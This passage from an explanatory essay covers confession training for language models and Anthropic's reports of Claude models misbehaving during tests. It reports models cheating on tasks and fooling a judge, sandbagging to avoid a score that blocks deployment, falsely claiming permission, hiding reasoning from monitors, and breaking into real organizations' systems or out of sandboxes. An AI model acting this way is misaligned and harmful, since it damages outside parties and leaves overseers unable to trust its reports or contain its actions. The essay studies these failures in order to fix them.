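| MATH, Qwen3-4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beats DPO throughout, but KTO does about as well as RePO without using regret. Small gaps between methods mean little here, since the larger model's MATH score with DPO is 56.7 in one of the paper's comparisons and 63.7 in another.

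A further experiment by Kim and colleagues supports the idea more directly. They added up to 30,000 training pairs that ranked a complete solution above the same solution with its ending cut off. On grade-school math, these pairs raised the smaller model's score with DPO from 72.6% to 77.7%, while its score with RePO stayed at about 80%. The model seems to have already learned from RePO what the extra pairs taught it under DPO. None of these tests measured whether a model became more careful.

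### Reports that outlast the agent's memory

Training can't correct an error that no trainer knows about. The agent that made the error may have the best information about it, but it loses that information when the episode ends.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to get that information from a model before it forgets. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession* after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for admitting it.

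In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without getting the lengths right, then admitted in its confession that it had failed. OpenAI had deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. During training, the judge caught fewer of the faulty answers because the model learned to fool it. The same judge also scored the confessions, but the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

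Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might cheat on a task but then admit it by comparing the odds of reward. If an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, cheating earns more. Admitting the trick is much easier than solving the task, because the model can show what it did. Even if a lie would fool the confession judge half the time, honesty earns more as long as the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time.

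In tests meant to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases on average, which is a larger share of its violations. If it broke instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it failed to admit 22% of its violations. Most omissions happened because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. The PocketOS agent mistook its guess for a fact before the deletion, so a confession at that point might not have mentioned the guess.

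Still, a trained confession is better evidence than the PocketOS one, because it doesn't depend on an upset customer asking for it and training has rewarded the model for accuracy instead of contrition. Developers can also request one after every task, including those that went well, which would give them a record of the uneventful deletions that a list of incidents leaves out. Every session of a memoryless agent follows the same policy, so an error report from one session is information about all the others, even if the agent doesn't remember writing it.

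Punishing reported errors could teach the model to stop reporting them. Suppose a trainer subtracts 10 for every error that comes to light, and would find 20% of errors without the model's help. A model that reports an error loses 10, while one that keeps quiet loses 2 on average, so training favors silence. This happens even if the model doesn't remember or foresee the punishment, because the update makes reporting less likely whenever reporting lowers the reward. Under OpenAI's scheme, reporting doesn't change the expected loss of 2, and an honest report earns something extra.

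This also means that the confession doesn't correct the error. Barak and colleagues point out that confessions report bad behavior instead of preventing it. Developers have to use what they learn to repair a faulty task, block an action or design better training for a later model. A model may also answer their questions honestly but leave out failures they didn't think to ask about. In a test of deliberate underperformance, confessions got worse with training. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it gave them to avoid a score that would have ruled out its deployment.

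### From an incident to a later model

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It acknowledged that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

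The models' own accounts were unreliable. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while insisting that nothing was real. A monitoring program flagged about 1% of its actions when the program could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, initially claimed in 75% of samples that it had permission. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that it had none. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, which fits the concern about punishing honest reports.

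A fourth incident shows that an agent also needs someone to report to. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed, as did seven later attempts to give up. The model then broke into another organization's systems. This happened in January, but Anthropic missed it in its first search and found it only in August.

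Anthropic then searched its training for causes and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it did find a decision that it now regards as "a mistake stemming from imperfect information." While training Mythos 5, the company had a few early tasks to teach a model when to stop. For some of these, developers took ordinary tasks, made them impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the stopping tasks and another without them. The second version also lost reward for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

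The company had worried that the tasks were making the model lazy. It now doubts this, but the worry was reasonable, since giving up too readily is another form of over-refusal. The penalty for questions could have the opposite effect and make the model too willing to act without asking. An agent like the one at PocketOS should ask before deleting a volume it isn't sure about, and the penalty will discourage this unless the trainer can tell necessary questions from unnecessary ones.

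Anthropic later returned to a halfway point in Mythos 5's training and continued from there with more of these tasks. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, started at 5.2. It fell to 2.8 with the extra tasks, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Both models started from the same weights, so this is fairly good evidence that the tasks helped, though the scenarios were simulated and another model assigned the scores.

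Training can spread bad habits as well. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simulation, this variant attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the regular models did.

Newer models behave better in similar situations. In simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. Anthropic also gave the models coding tasks they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment they were supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 never did.

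These drops could have several causes. Since Mythos 5, Anthropic has removed flawed training tasks, added tasks that teach models when to stop, and changed other parts of the training. To measure how much any one change contributed, Anthropic would have to train versions of the same model that differ only in that change. Anthropic is also cautious about how far the results of the hacking exercises apply to the real world. The newer models took severely harmful actions only when they said, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.
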